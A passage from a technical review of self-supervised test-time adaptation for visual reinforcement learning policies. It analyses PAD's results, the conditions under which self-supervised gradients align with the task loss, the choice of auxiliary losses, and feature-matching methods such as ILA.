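The same paper introduces a new test, DrawerWorld, in which a simulated arm opens or closes a drawer. The policies were trained with a grid texture and then tested on a plain black surface and five textures taken from photographs. Over these six surfaces, PAD opened the drawer in 49% of attempts on average, compared with 30% for plain SAC. PAD raised the success rate from 35% to 81% on metal but made no difference on marble, where both policies succeeded in 3% of attempts. When closing the drawer, a task in which the gripper hides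 the handle, both succeeded in about 13% of attempts. On the original grid texture, PAD opened the drawer less often than SAC, in 84% of attempts compared with 98%.

*Unsupervised Visual Attention and Invariance for Reinforcement Learning* attributes the failures to the fixed policy head, which cannot adjust to the changed features when unfamiliar textures require large changes to the encoder. This is plausible, but the experiment does not include a jointly trained policy kept frozen during deployment, so the gains on new textures and the loss on the old one could each come from joint training, adaptation or both.

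Hansen and Wang, who both worked on PAD, extended its evaluation to harder video backgrounds. With the whole background replaced, PAD's return on walking was 93 out of a possible 1,000, compared with 56 for a frozen policy trained with random cropping, so even the adapted policy failed to walk. On standing, PAD scored 278 and the frozen policy 231. Yoneda and colleagues likewise measured only modest gains under strong distractions, from 213 to 279 with new backgrounds and from 319 to 326 with a moved camera.

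*Adapting PAD to Trifinger Robotic Manipulation in Causal World*, a recent student project by St-Aubin, separates the effect of joint training from that of adaptation in a small test without images. St-Aubin gave a simulated three-fingered robot its joint positions and goal coordinates directly, then moved the goals away from their training positions. Updating the full encoder made the policy unstable, so St-Aubin updated only the scale and offset parameters of the normalisation layers. With the goals moved by 3 centimetres, the jointly trained policy succeeded in 10% of 30 trials without updates, 40% when updates were reset each episode, and 60% when they carried over between episodes.

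The average rewards in those three conditions were almost identical, at 228, 230 and 227. The updates may have moved the fingers just far enough to cross the threshold for success without improving the overall movement much. The benefit of joint training is also hard to interpret here, because the policy trained without the inverse-dynamics head never succeeded, even with the goals in their original positions.

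## When the self-supervised gradient helps control

PAD's updates lower the self-supervised loss L, but the agent's success depends on the task loss J, which can't be computed without reward. The same update rule raised the return on most of Hansen and colleagues' tasks and lowered it in Bodnar and colleagues' longer runs. To a first approximation, a gradient step on L also lowers J when the angle between the gradients of the two losses is less than 90 degrees.

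### The first-order condition

Let g_L be the gradient of L with respect to the encoder's weights θ_e, and g_J the gradient of J with respect to the same weights. One step of gradient descent on L with learning rate η moves the weights to θ_e − η g_L. For a small step, the task loss becomes

J(θ_e − η g_L) ≈ J(θ_e) − η ⟨g_J, g_L⟩

where ⟨g_J, g_L⟩ is the inner product, the sum of the products of matching entries. If it is positive, the angle between the gradients is less than 90 degrees and J falls. If it is negative, the step raises J even though it lowers L.

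This approximation gets worse as the step gets longer, because g_J changes along the way. Suppose J is β-smooth, which means that its gradient changes by at most β times the distance moved. Then

J(θ_e − η g_L) ≤ J(θ_e) − η ⟨g_J, g_L⟩ + ½ β η² ‖g_L‖²

The last term grows with the square of η, so this bound guarantees an improvement only when

0 < η < 2 ⟨g_J, g_L⟩ / (β ‖g_L‖²)

The guarantee is strongest in the middle of this range, where J falls by at least cos²φ ‖g_J‖² / (2β), with φ the angle between the gradients. A step on J itself, which uses rewards, guarantees a decrease of ‖g_J‖² / (2β). If the cosine is 0.1, the self-supervised step guarantees only a hundredth of that decrease.

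PAD's optimiser, Adam, complicates this because it rescales each weight's gradient separately, so its update to the encoder generally points in a different direction from −g_L. The relevant inner product is therefore between g_J and the actual update.

Joint training does not by itself make the inner product positive. At a minimum of J + αL, the encoder's total gradient is zero, so

g_J = −α g_L

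Either both gradients are zero or they point in opposite directions, in which case a small step to reduce L makes the policy worse. Real training stops near a minimum at best, and this relation holds on average over the training data, not for every transition. The relation is still consistent with PAD's slightly lower return on walking when it adapted in the original training environment. Hansen and colleagues suggest that such changes are small because the policy has already fully learned the self-supervised task there, which would make g_L close to zero.

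Adaptation can therefore help at deployment only if the visual shift raises both losses and the same change of weights lowers both again. Joint training does not guarantee this. In CRLMaze, inverse-dynamics updates lowered the score in all four changed mazes. *MT3* (2021) reports a similar failure in image recognition with BYOL, a self-supervised method that trains a network to give matching features to two altered versions of an image. Adapting a jointly trained classifier with the BYOL loss lowered its accuracy on corrupted photographs by 0.5% on average, and ten gradient steps lowered it further.

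### The theorem and its limits

Sun and colleagues turned the condition into a theorem about a single test image *x* with label *y*. They assume that the main loss l_m is differentiable, convex and β-smooth in the weights, and that the gradients of l_m and of the self-supervised loss l_s never exceed a length G. If

⟨∇l_m(*x*, *y*), ∇l_s(*x*)⟩ > ε

for some positive ε, then one gradient step on l_s with learning rate η = ε / (βG²) strictly lowers l_m on that image. Putting this learning rate into the smoothness bound gives a reduction of at least ε² / (2βG²).

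That last calculation does not use convexity, although Sun and colleagues' proof does. The non-convexity of deep networks is therefore a smaller obstacle to applying the one-step result to a policy than the effect of the policy's actions on what happens next. The theorem covers the loss on the same image that supplied the update, whereas PAD updates on the last transition and then acts on a new image. J also depends on the rest of the episode, including states the agent reaches only because its weights changed. A slightly different action can make a walking figure fall, so J may change too abruptly for any useful β. The condition would also have to hold again after every update, about 250 times in a normal episode.

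The agent also cannot check the condition, because estimating g_J in the test environment requires reward, and with reward the agent could train on J directly. Researchers can measure the inner product in a simulator, but only for the shifts they have simulated.

Sun and colleagues also give a small linear model that shows what the condition requires. A shared matrix turns the input into features, and each head takes a weighted sum of those features. The inner product of the two gradients is then

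(task error) × (self-supervised error) × ⟨task head, self-supervised head⟩ × ‖*x*‖²

The inner product of the task and self-supervised gradients is positive when both predictions err in the same direction and the two heads weight the features similarly. If the heads are perpendicular, the self-supervised update does not change the task prediction, however much it improves the self-supervised one.

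To test the idea on a deep network, they used the labels of 75 sets of corrupted photographs, covering 15 corruptions at five levels of severity. For each set, they compared the average inner product with the reduction in error from test-time training. The correlation was 0.93 for the standard version and 0.89 for the online version. This is strong evidence that gradient alignment predicts which kinds of corruption test-time training helps with. It is weaker evidence about individual images, because each point averages over a whole test set.

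### A worked example in closed loop

The cart from the earlier example can illustrate the condition for a policy that acts repeatedly. When the cart is at position *s*, the image is now *o* = *gs* + *b*, where *g* is the contrast and *b* the brightness. The encoder still multiplies the image by *w* to get the feature *z*. The inverse dynamics model predicts the action as *k*(*z*′ − *z*), where *z*′ is the feature after the move, and the policy now chooses *a* = −0.5*z*. During training, *g* = *w* = *k* = 1 and *b* = 0, so each move halves the cart's distance from its target at zero.

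Now halve the contrast, so that *g* = 0.5. With the old encoder, each move covers only a quarter of the remaining distance. For an action of 1, with *k* fixed at 1, the self-supervised loss and its gradient are

L = (1 − 0.5*w*)²  and  dL/d*w* = 0.5(*w* − 2)

With a learning rate of 0.4, *w* goes from 1 to 1.2, then to 1.36, and continues towards 2, closing a fifth of the remaining gap at each step. At *w* = 2, each move again halves the distance.

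The task loss here is the squared difference between the policy's action and the correct action, −0.5*s*. Its gradient is 0.125*s*²(*w* − 2), which is zero when the cart is at the target and has the same sign as the gradient of L everywhere else. The two gradients agree throughout the correction, and the step size is small enough not to overshoot.

If adaptation also updates *k*, the feature again recovers to only 0.71 of the position. Each move then covers about 35% of the remaining distance, compared with 25% without adaptation and 50% originally. In PAD's test, however, keeping the self-supervised head fixed made little difference.

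The same example suggests how PAD could help when the physics changes. Suppose the images stay as they were in training, but the cart has a weaker motor, so an action moves it only half as far. The inverse dynamics model again predicts half the true action, and the update again raises *w* to 2. The feature is now twice the position, which misdescribes the scene but makes the policy command twice the movement. The weak motor delivers half of that, so the cart halves its distance with each move, as before. This works because the policy's action is proportional to the feature. The correction would be less exact for a cube that sticks to a tablecloth until the push is hard enough.

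### Errors that leave the loss unchanged

A change of brightness, by contrast, adds a constant offset that cancels in the difference between two features, as in the earlier example. L is therefore already zero, and no gradient reaches the encoder. With *g* = 1 and *b* = 1, the policy's action is −0.5(*s* + 1), and the cart settles at −1 instead of 0. No learning rate or number of updates can fix this, because g_L is zero while g_J is not.

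More generally, suppose a visual shift changes the features from *z* to *T*(*z*). The shift does not affect the self-supervised loss if

π_s(*T*(*z*), *T*(*z*′)) = π_s(*z*, *z*′)

for the transitions that the agent meets. The policy's action stays the same only if π_a(*T*(*z*)) = π_a(*z*). Whenever the first equation holds and the second does not, the policy makes errors that the update has no reason to correct. In a pushing task, for instance, a shift might distort only the features that represent the target disc. Those features may contribute nothing to predicting the arm's last action, but the policy head needs them to choose the next one.

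Updating the self-supervised head makes this problem worse, because the head can then also learn to compensate for changes it could not ignore at first.

PAD's real self-supervised head receives both sets of features, not just their difference, so a change of brightness would probably affect its predictions. Whether the resulting gradient would be strong and point in a useful direction depends on what the head learned in training. In image recognition, for example, Sun and colleagues' rotation task did not help on aeroplane photographs. Many of these had black margins on two sides, which revealed the rotation whatever the aeroplane looked like.

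Some shifts combine an error that the update can correct with one that it cannot. Suppose the contrast halves and the brightness also rises by 1, so that the image is 0.5*s* + 1. The update still raises *w* from 1 to 2, and L still falls to zero. The cart now moves as follows:

| Start | Encoder | After 1 move | After 2 moves | After 3 moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | unadapted (*w* = 1) | 4 | 2.5 | 1.38 |
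| 6 | adapted (*w* = 2) | 2 | 0 | −1 |
| 0 | unadapted (*w* = 1) | −0.5 | −0.88 | −1.16 |
| 0 | adapted (*w* = 2) | −1 | −1.5 | −1.75 |

Both versions end up at −2, but the adapted one gets there faster. If the cart starts at 6, this brings it closer to its target during the first three moves, but if it starts at the target, this takes it further away. The self-supervised gradient points the same way in both cases, while the task gradient changes sign. The same update could therefore help an agent early in an episode and hurt it later, with no sign of this in L.

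Matching the feature distribution to the one from training is a possible remedy, but in closed loop it can miss such errors too. When only the brightness has changed, the cart comes to rest at −1, where its feature is exactly 0, the same value it had at rest in training.

### When the self-supervised task takes over

Even a self-supervised loss that responds to the shift can make the encoder less useful for the main task. Liu, Kothari and colleagues (2021) studied this in *TTT++*, using image recognition and a small artificial problem with two crescent-shaped groups of points. The main task is to tell which crescent a point belongs to, and the self-supervised task is to tell which side of a straight line it lies on. They trained a small network to over 99% accuracy on both tasks, then rotated and shifted the points in 150 different ways and adapted the encoder using the line task alone.

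Adaptation worked well when the shift was mild, but much less well as the shift grew. In one severe case, where the unadapted network was right 50% of the time, the update moved the boundary between the crescents even further from the correct one. Liu and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, in which the encoder rearranges its features to suit the line task and so mixes up the crescents. When they also penalised changes in the mean and covariance of the features relative to training, accuracy in the same case rose to 93%.

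They also asked how accurate the main task can be once the features fit the self-supervised task completely. Suppose the features contain no information about the main label beyond the self-supervised label, and their distribution matches training. For two equally common classes whose labels agree with the self-supervised labels with probability *p*, the accuracy on the main task is then

*p*² + (1 − *p*)²

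With *p* = 0.9 this is 82%, and with *p* = 0.7 it is 58%, barely better than guessing. So a model can solve the self-supervised task perfectly and still discard much of what the main task needs. For a policy, the equivalent would be an encoder that kept only enough information to recover the last action.

The choice of self-supervised task and the penalty on changed features both mattered on photographs. Liu and colleagues replaced rotation prediction with contrastive learning, which trains the encoder to give similar features to two altered versions of the same image and different features to different images. The average error rates were:

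| Method | Corrupted photographs (CIFAR-10-C) | Synthetic to real images (VisDA-C) |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 29.1% | 58.7% |
| Feature matching alone | 11.9% | 39.6% |
| Contrastive learning alone | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Both | 9.8% | 22.5% |

Rotation prediction had an error of 14.3% on the corrupted photographs. These comparisons use the same unadapted baseline for methods that were trained differently, so they do not isolate the effect of the updates.

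### Measuring gradient conflict during training

While reward or labels are available, an algorithm can measure the alignment and respond to it. Du, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018), in *Adapting Auxiliary Losses Using Gradient Similarity*, use an auxiliary gradient only when its cosine similarity with the main gradient is not negative. The test has to be repeated because the alignment can change as the parameters change. In their example, the main loss is (θ − 10)² and the auxiliary loss is θ². At θ = −20, both gradients push θ up. At θ = 5, the main gradient pushes it up towards 10, but the auxiliary gradient pushes it down towards 0. They prove that, with small enough steps, a rule of this kind converges to a local minimum of the main loss, though possibly more slowly than training without the auxiliary loss.

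The cosine test was tried on agents learning to navigate small grids. The auxiliary loss trained them to imitate a teacher that had learned on the same grid with an extra reward, since removed, so the teacher was helpful at first and misleading later. After 10,000 training steps, agents that used the cosine test scored about 3 points, while those that learned from reward alone and those that always added the imitation gradient scored slightly above 1. But when the teacher had learned exactly the right task, always imitating it worked better than using the test, because noise in the gradients made the test reject useful updates.

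Du and colleagues stress that the cosine is a local measure. A negative value at one step does not prove that the auxiliary loss slows learning overall, since a temporary setback may lead to better features. A cosine of 1 is not ideal, because the auxiliary step then only has the same effect as a higher learning rate.

Recent measurements suggest that gradient conflicts are common. *CORD* (2026) trained a language-model agent on a simulated shopping task using both reward and imitation of a teacher. The two gradients had a negative cosine in 48.2% of 2,741 batches. *AcrossVAM2.0* (2026) trained a video generator with an auxiliary loss for tracking points. Its gradients conflicted in 41% to 58% of the last 100 updates, depending on the random seed, although the average cosine was within 0.004 of zero. Many steps can therefore be harmful even when the average cosine is near zero. However, two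 unrelated gradients in a large network would also conflict about half the time, so these counts may partly reflect unrelated losses.

*MInCo* (2025) comes closer to visual control. It examines agents that learn world models, which predict future observations or features, on a walking task with visual distractions. For four earlier methods, the encoder gradients of two training losses agreed in fewer than half of the measurements. One loss rewards accurate reconstruction of the image, and the other, a KL term, penalises the gap between the features inferred from an image and those predicted before the agent sees it. Neither is the task loss, so the result shows conflict within the self-supervised training but does not show that this training conflicts with control.

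None of these measurements comes from a deployed policy adapting without reward. *T3R* (2026) tries to work around the missing main-task gradient in graph neural networks. During training, it learns rotations that align the gradients of the main and self-supervised tasks, and at test time it uses the self-supervised gradient to construct a substitute for the main one. The substitute depends on the relationship learned in training, which a large shift may break. *CTA* (2025) avoids joint training, which it describes as a known source of gradient interference. Instead, it trains a self-supervised image encoder to match the features of a frozen encoder that learned from labels. This may give adaptation a better starting point, but the main-task gradient is still unavailable at test time.

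### What recent theory assumes

Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Learnability of Test-Time Adaptation*, analyse how quickly a model can recover after a shift. They assume alignment from the start. In the notation used above, their assumption is

⟨g_L, g_J⟩ ≥ *c* ‖g_J‖² − ζ

for all weights within some distance of the original ones, where *c* is positive and ζ allows for imperfections in the self-supervised loss. They consider the assumption unlikely to hold over the whole range of possible weights. This supports keeping the encoder close to its trained state, but closeness alone is not enough. In the brightness example, g_L is zero at the original weights, so the inequality holds only if ζ is large enough to cover the entire task error.

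Their definition of recovery has a similar limit. They compare the adapted model with the nearby model that has the lowest self-supervised loss, not the one that performs best on the task, so the cart that settles at −1 counts as fully recovered.

Zhou, Yang and colleagues also calculate how much information is lost when consecutive observations are similar. If the dependence between observations falls by a factor of four with each time step, a batch of 100 is equivalent to 20 independent observations in their bound. Camera frames from a moving robot are probably more dependent than that, and PAD's batch consists of 32 crops of one transition. The gradient from a single batch may therefore not point in a useful direction, even when the average gradient over the test environment does.

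The number of steps matters as well. Wakayama (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic View of Test-Time Training*, studies models that adapt to a few labelled examples before making a prediction. In a linear approximation, *T* gradient steps fit a fraction

1 − (1 − ρλ)^*T*

of the error in each direction, where ρ is a scaled learning rate and λ measures how strongly the examples constrain that direction. The cart's encoder follows the same formula with ρλ = 0.2. More steps fit more of the real error but also more of the noise, so the best number depends on how noisy the examples are. The updates also have to act in directions that affect the new prediction. Wakayama proves that fixed step counts and fixed choices of which weights to update can both fail when the shift changes. PAD fixes both, and it lacks the labels that Wakayama's analysis uses to choose them.

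The order in which images arrive can also change the effect of an update, even when the images themselves stay the same. In *When Should We Intervene at Test Time?*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) adapted an image classifier by recomputing its normalisation statistics on each batch and averaging its predictions over each image and its mirror image. This worked well when the batches contained a mixture of classes. When the same images arrived grouped by class, accuracy fell to 22.6%, compared with 50.9% for the unchanged model. The method uses no self-supervised gradient, but a policy faces the same kind of risk, since a robot stuck in one position keeps giving its encoder nearly identical images.

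## Choosing the self-supervised task

A self-supervised update helps control only if its gradient roughly agrees with the task gradient, which depends largely on the choice of loss. Hansen and colleagues tried inverse dynamics, rotation prediction and a contrastive loss in PAD. Inverse dynamics worked best for controlling simulated bodies, but in a maze it turned a good policy into a bad one, even when the maze had not changed.

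### What each loss keeps

Training on a loss encourages an encoder to keep the information that lowers that loss, and the rest may be lost. Ivashkov and colleagues show this with images of a triangle that can move and turn. They trained an encoder with inverse and forward dynamics losses, froze it, and trained a decoder to reconstruct the image from the features. The decoder produced a sharp triangle when the actions controlled both position and angle. When the actions controlled only position and the triangle turned at random, it produced a blob, an average over all angles.

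Rotation prediction captures the layout of the scene more than the effects of the agent's actions. The loss is still in use. *Learning from Another Angle* (2026), for example, adapts vision-language models with it.

The contrastive loss comes from CURL, a 2020 method for reinforcement learning from images, which matches the features of random crops of the same observation and separates the features of different observations. Anything that differs between two images can help lower this loss, including a video playing in the background. *Provable RL with Exogenous Distractors via Multistep Inverse Dynamics* (Efroni, Misra and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the problem with an agent walking past a pond. A contrastive model trained to distinguish real transitions from fake ones can use the positions of the ducks, so it may represent the same spot on the path differently for every arrangement of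 ducks. CURL compares crops instead of transitions, but it carries a similar risk.

### Results on control tasks

Hansen and colleagues compared the three losses on the DeepMind Control tasks with random colours. The table gives the mean returns for rotation prediction and CURL, with the change that adaptation by inverse dynamics produced on the same task:

| Task | Rotation, frozen | Rotation, adapted | CURL, frozen | CURL, adapted | Change with inverse dynamics |
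|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk | 335 | 330 | 445 | 495 | +62 |
| Stand | 673 | 653 | 662 | 753 | +54 |
| Swing up a pole | 493 | 477 | 454 | 413 | +45 |
| Balance a pole | 710 | 734 | 782 | 763 | +13 |
| Catch a ball in a cup | 291 | 314 | 231 | 332 | +92 |
| Spin an object | 695 | 689 | 691 | 588 | +46 |
| Turn an object | 283 | 230 | 202 | 186 | +21 |
| Run | 127 | 135 | 202 | 211 | +38 |
| Reach a target | 99 | 120 | 325 | 378 | +13 |

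Adapting with rotation prediction improved the return on four of the nine tasks but lowered the average by about 3 points. Adapting with CURL improved it on five and raised the average by 14 points, although it lowered the return on spinning an object by 103. Adapting with inverse dynamics improved the return on all nine tasks and raised the average by 43 points.

The choice of loss also affected scores before any test-time update. Joint training with inverse dynamics raised the plain policy's average from 467 to 489, while CURL lowered it to 444 and rotation prediction to 412. But no loss was best on every task. On reaching, the CURL policy scored 325 while frozen and 378 after adaptation, compared with 214 for PAD with inverse dynamics.

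Hansen and colleagues argue that inverse dynamics suits motor control because it relates observations directly to actions, while the other two losses use only observations. They also suggest that adaptation helps most on tasks that depend heavily on vision. To measure this dependence, they trained a blind agent that received only its own previous actions. In the unchanged environment, the blind agent scored 646 on balancing, compared with 978 for the plain policy, and balancing was among the tasks where adaptation helped least. Running does not fit this pattern. The blind agent scored 264 there, compared with 387 for the plain policy, but adaptation by inverse dynamics raised the return under new colours by 31%, the largest relative gain on any task.

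### Results in the maze

In CRLMaze, the agent sees the maze from its own position and chooses among three actions. Hansen and colleagues trained each agent with advantage actor-critic (A2C), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, and tested it from 20 starting positions. These are the mean scores over ten training runs:

| Maze | Plain | Randomized | Inverse dynamics, frozen | Inverse dynamics, adapted | Rotation, frozen | Rotation, adapted |
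|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training maze | 371 | −355 | 585 | −416 | 729 | 681 |
| New walls | −380 | −260 | −302 | −428 | −206 | −74 |
| New floor | −320 | −438 | −47 | −530 | −294 | −209 |
| New ceiling | −171 | −400 | 166 | −508 | 128 | 281 |
| New lighting | −30 | −310 | 239 | −460 | −84 | 312 |

With rotation prediction, adaptation raised the score in all four changed mazes, by 192 points on average. The runs vary so much that only the gain under new lighting, where the score rose from −84 to 312, is more than twice its standard error. This calculation assumes that the two columns are independent, which is probably too cautious, as on the control tasks.

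With inverse dynamics, adaptation lowered the score in every maze. Under new lighting, the score fell from 239 to −460. In the training maze, where the images had not changed, it fell from 585 to −416, a loss of about 3.6 standard errors. The updates themselves caused the losses, since the adapted agent scored between −416 and −530 in all five mazes, whether or not the maze had changed.

The inverse-dynamics head had been useful before adaptation began. Over the four changed mazes, the frozen agent trained with it averaged 14, compared with −225 for the plain agent and −114 for the frozen agent trained with rotation prediction. With the new floor, the frozen inverse-dynamics agent even beat the adapted rotation agent, scoring −47 against −209. A self-supervised task can therefore improve a policy during training and still be the wrong one to keep optimising after deployment.

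### Why the updates did damage

Hansen and colleagues give two reasons why inverse dynamics failed in the maze. One is that predicting an action from a small set of discrete choices may be too easy to teach the encoder much. The other is that the self-supervised task's features and gradients have to correlate sufficiently with those of the main task, and navigation depends more on understanding the scene than on motor control.

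The first reason could explain why adaptation did not help, but not why it caused a fall of 1,001 points. If the agent had mastered an easy prediction task, the loss and its gradient would be close to zero in the training maze, and adaptation would change little. This fits rotation prediction, which lost 48 points in that maze. It also roughly fits the control tasks, where updating with inverse dynamics in the unchanged environment lowered the mean return on all nine tasks, but by only 9 points on average.

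Weak correlation is a better explanation, but it is also incomplete. Updates in unrelated directions would tend to cancel out, so a fall this large suggests either very large steps or a consistent push in a harmful direction. Joint training allows such a push, because the two gradients can point in opposite directions at the end of training. The step size may also have contributed. The published CRLMaze settings are for rotation prediction and use a learning rate at deployment that is a tenth of the training rate. A rate that suits rotation prediction may not suit another loss.

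Batch composition may be another cause. During training, the agent learned from 20 parallel copies of the maze, so its batches mixed different actions. At deployment, each batch contains a single action, which the self-supervised head can learn to predict regardless of the images. Cross-entropy loss never quite reaches zero, so an agent that turns left for many steps keeps getting updates towards "left". A squared error on a continuous action has no gradient once the prediction is right, which may be why the control tasks suffered less. Rotation prediction probably avoids the problem because its batches can mix all four angles.

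The available scores are not enough to confirm this explanation, but researchers could test it in the training maze, where reward is available. They could measure the angle between the two gradients, then repeat the adaptation with batches drawn from many past transitions.

A simple safety check before deployment is to run the adaptation in the training environment and reject any self-supervised task that substantially lowers the return. This would have ruled out inverse dynamics for the maze. Passing the check does not guarantee a benefit. On pole balancing, adaptation lowered the return by only 3 points in the unchanged environment, but it did not help with video backgrounds, where the return went from 691 to 687.

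### Objects the agent does not control

Inverse dynamics has a more basic limitation that remains even with unlimited data and varied batches. In *Which Mutual-Information Representation Learning Objectives are Sufficient for Control?*, Rakelly, Gupta and colleagues (2021) ask which losses guarantee features good enough for the task. They call features sufficient for the optimal policy if any two states with the same features also have the same optimal behaviour.

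In a simple game, a paddle moves left or right along a row of squares to catch a falling fruit. If the paddle is on square 3, it should go left when the fruit is above square 1 and right when the fruit is above square 5. An encoder that outputs only the paddle's position solves the inverse dynamics task perfectly, because a move from square 3 to square 4 reveals the action wherever the fruit is. But it gives both states the same features, so a policy cannot use them to choose the correct action in each state, even though the inverse dynamics loss is zero.

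Rakelly and colleagues proved that the inverse objective is insufficient in general, even when the features must also predict the current reward. In a game like this one, they trained encoders on 50,000 transitions from random play, froze them, and trained agents on their features. Agents using the inverse-dynamics features learned more slowly and ended with a lower return, and a decoder could not accurately recover the fruit's position from those features. When random coloured circles filled the background, the gap between inverse dynamics and the better objectives widened. Rakelly and colleagues compare the missing information about the fruit to the colour of a traffic light, which a driver does not control but needs to know.

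The columns and lanterns in CRLMaze pose the same problem. When the agent turns, the whole view slides sideways, so the walls alone are enough to identify the action. Minimizing the loss at deployment therefore does not require keeping the features that distinguish a column from a lantern.

A forward objective avoids this gap. Rakelly and colleagues proved that features are sufficient for any reward if they maximise the information that the current features and action carry about the next features. Such features capture the fruit's fall because it is predictable, but they also capture every predictable distraction, such as a looping video.

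This guarantee does not extend to every loss that predicts the next features. *Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models* (Toso, LeCun and colleagues, 2026) studies world models that combine such prediction with a penalty against collapsed features. It shows that training can reach the lowest possible loss while discarding an unstable part of the state, where small deviations grow, such as the tilt of a balanced pole. No controller can then stabilise the system from those features. This is compatible with the guarantee because a penalty that keeps features varied is weaker than an objective that rewards all predictable information. The paper adds an inverse dynamics loss, which complements the prediction loss by encouraging the encoder to keep what the actions influence.

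### Predicting actions over several steps

Even for things the agent does control, a single transition may contain too little information. In an example adapted from *Guaranteed Discovery of Control-Endogenous Latent States with Multi-Step Inverse Models* (Lamb, Islam and colleagues, 2022), an agent on a ring of six positions can step clockwise, step anticlockwise or stay. An encoder could give opposite positions the same features, so that 1 matches 4, 2 matches 5 and 3 matches 6. A one-step inverse model would still predict every action perfectly, because a clockwise step from 1 or 4 always leads to 2 or 5, and an anticlockwise step leads to 6 or 3. But if the reward is at position 1, the agent cannot tell whether it is there or at position 4.

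Looking further ahead exposes the error. An agent that starts at 1 can be at 4 three steps later only if it moved in the same direction each time, so its first action was not to stay. It can be back at 1 if it stayed three times. Telling 1 from 4 now improves the prediction of the first action. Lamb and colleagues build their method, AC-State, on this idea, with the loss

L = −log P( *a_t* | *f*(*o_t*), *f*(*o_t+k*), *k* )

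where *f* is the encoder and *k* is a random number of steps up to some maximum. Among the encoders with the lowest loss, the method looks for the one with the fewest distinct outputs, which removes information that does not help predict the action.

In a test of AC-State, a real robot arm moved between nine positions, surrounded by a television, flashing lights and moving toys. After the arm had moved randomly for six hours, a small network trained on AC-State's features identified its position with 99.8% accuracy. The accuracy was 86.8% with one-step inverse dynamics, 33.1% with a contrastive loss and 20.8% with an encoder trained to reconstruct the image. The one-step encoder also ignored the distractions, but it merged the three positions in the middle row, as the theory predicted.

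Efroni and colleagues had proved a related result a year earlier. Their algorithm predicts which whole sequence of actions led to an observation, and drops one of two sequences when the predictor cannot tell them apart. The number of samples it needs grows in proportion to

(*SA*)² *H* log(|F| / δ)

where *S* is the number of states the agent can control, *A* the number of actions, *H* the length of an episode, |F| the number of candidate predictors and δ the permitted chance of failure. The number of possible backgrounds does not appear directly, so a busier scene need not require more data.

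These guarantees depend on strict conditions. AC-State's proof assumes finitely many controllable states, deterministic effects of actions, and a way to get from any state to any other. The data must cover all those states, and the actions must not depend on the distractors. Levine, Stone and Zhang (2024) found in *Multistep Inverse Is Not All You Need* that these assumptions are not enough. If any state can be reached from any other within *D* steps, AC-State may have to look ahead up to 2*D*² + *D* steps (21 when *D* = 3), not *D* as Lamb and colleagues had claimed.

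Levine and colleagues also showed that looking further ahead may never help when the system is periodic. In the ring without the option to stay, which Lamb and colleagues use, every move switches between odd and even positions. The number of steps therefore determines whether the agent is at 1 or 4, so telling them apart does not improve any multi-step prediction. Levine and colleagues add a forward loss on the features, which provably restores the guarantee. In this ring, however, the forward loss does not separate opposite positions either. The switch between odd and even positions happens whatever the agent does, so it can count as background under the theory.

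The guarantee also doesn't cover the falling fruit. It covers only what the agent can influence and what affects the agent's movement, such as an obstacle, and it assumes that reward depends on nothing else. The fruit is neither, so it counts as a distractor, and an ideal multi-step encoder would remove it.

A deployed policy also violates most of the proofs' conditions. Its movements are usually continuous, it visits only part of the state space, and under a visual shift its actions may well depend on the background. Multi-step prediction is a promising loss for training an encoder, but the proofs do not show that updating the encoder with it at deployment is safe.

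### Selecting or learning a loss

Hansen and colleagues left the automatic choice of a self-supervised task to future work. *T3R* automates it by measuring the cosine between the gradients of the main task and each candidate during training, and choosing the candidate with the highest value. The main task was to predict the next state of a water distribution network, and the model was tested on a different network from the one it was trained on. Of 12 candidates, hiding the values at some nodes and reconstructing them had by far the highest cosine, 0.12, and one adaptation step with it reduced the prediction error by 31%. The other two candidates with a cosine above 0.01 reduced the error by 4% and 6%. The remaining nine ranged from a 6% increase in error to a 5% reduction, so the cosine was of little use for predicting how the weaker candidates would perform.

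Node reconstruction gave the largest improvement, reducing the error from 5.81 to 3.99, but its final error was only slightly lower than that of a task based on the network's edges. The edge task started at 4.28 and ended at 4.07, with a cosine very close to zero. As in the maze, a comparison of self-supervised tasks has to include how well each trained model performs before it adapts.

Another option is to learn the loss itself. *Learning to Learn How to Learn* (2018) uses a neural network as the loss for a navigating agent. The network takes the agent's recent internal states and its policy as input, and it is trained so that lowering its output makes the agent navigate better. This trains the gradient of the learned loss to agree with that of the navigation objective in the training scenes, but does not ensure that they agree in scenes that look very different.

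*CF-JEPA* (2026) uses inverse dynamics to divide a world model's features into a controllable and an uncontrollable part, and keeps both. This made the world model more robust than the standard inverse dynamics loss did. In principle, such an encoder could keep information about the fruit and mark it as something the actions do not move.

*Efficient Test-Time Adaptation For Robot Policies* tests an objective from the main task. Many reinforcement-learning algorithms train a critic, a network that predicts the future reward of an action, alongside the policy. At deployment, the baseline version of the method freezes the critic and updates the policy to choose actions with high predicted reward on recent observations. This recovered a significant part of the lost performance without any new rewards. The objective suits changed physics better than changed images, because a visual shift affects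 a critic that takes camera images as well as the policy. If the policy and critic shared an encoder, an update could also raise the predicted reward by distorting the features, without improving the action.

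## Keeping the encoder's features close to those of training

PAD keeps only the network's weights from training, and during deployment it changes both the encoder and the self-supervised head. Its loss contains no information about the features from before the visual shift. Two later methods keep such information and use it to guide adaptation. Invariance through Latent Alignment (ILA; Yoneda and colleagues, 2021) stores features from the training environment and moves the new features towards them. MoVie (Yang and colleagues, 2023) freezes a forward dynamics model learned in training and adapts the encoder until that model predicts the new features correctly. Neither method adds a self-supervised head to the policy's original training.

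### How ILA matches features

ILA compares features from two environments, so the agent should behave in the same way in both. Yoneda and colleagues simply let it choose actions uniformly at random. In the training environment, the encoder turns each observation into 100 numbers, and the agent stores the features *z*, the action *a* and the next features *z*′. The store has room for a million such transitions. Two networks then learn from it, a forward model *C*_fwd and an inverse model *C*_inv. Their combined error is

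L_dyn = ‖ *C*_fwd(*z*, *a*) − *z*′ ‖² + ‖ *C*_inv(*z*, *z*′) − *a* ‖²

After 100,000 training steps, ILA freezes both models. In the test environment, *z* and *z*′ come from the new images, and only the encoder can change to lower the loss. In PAD, the self-supervised head can lower the loss by adapting to incorrect features, which ILA prevents by freezing the models.

A third network, the discriminator *D*, compares the features themselves. It gives each feature vector a score, and it learns to give the stored features higher scores than the new ones. The encoder learns to raise the scores of the new ones. Both use the quantity

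J_adv = E_train[ *D*(*z*) ] + E_test[ 1 − *D*(π_e(*o*)) ]

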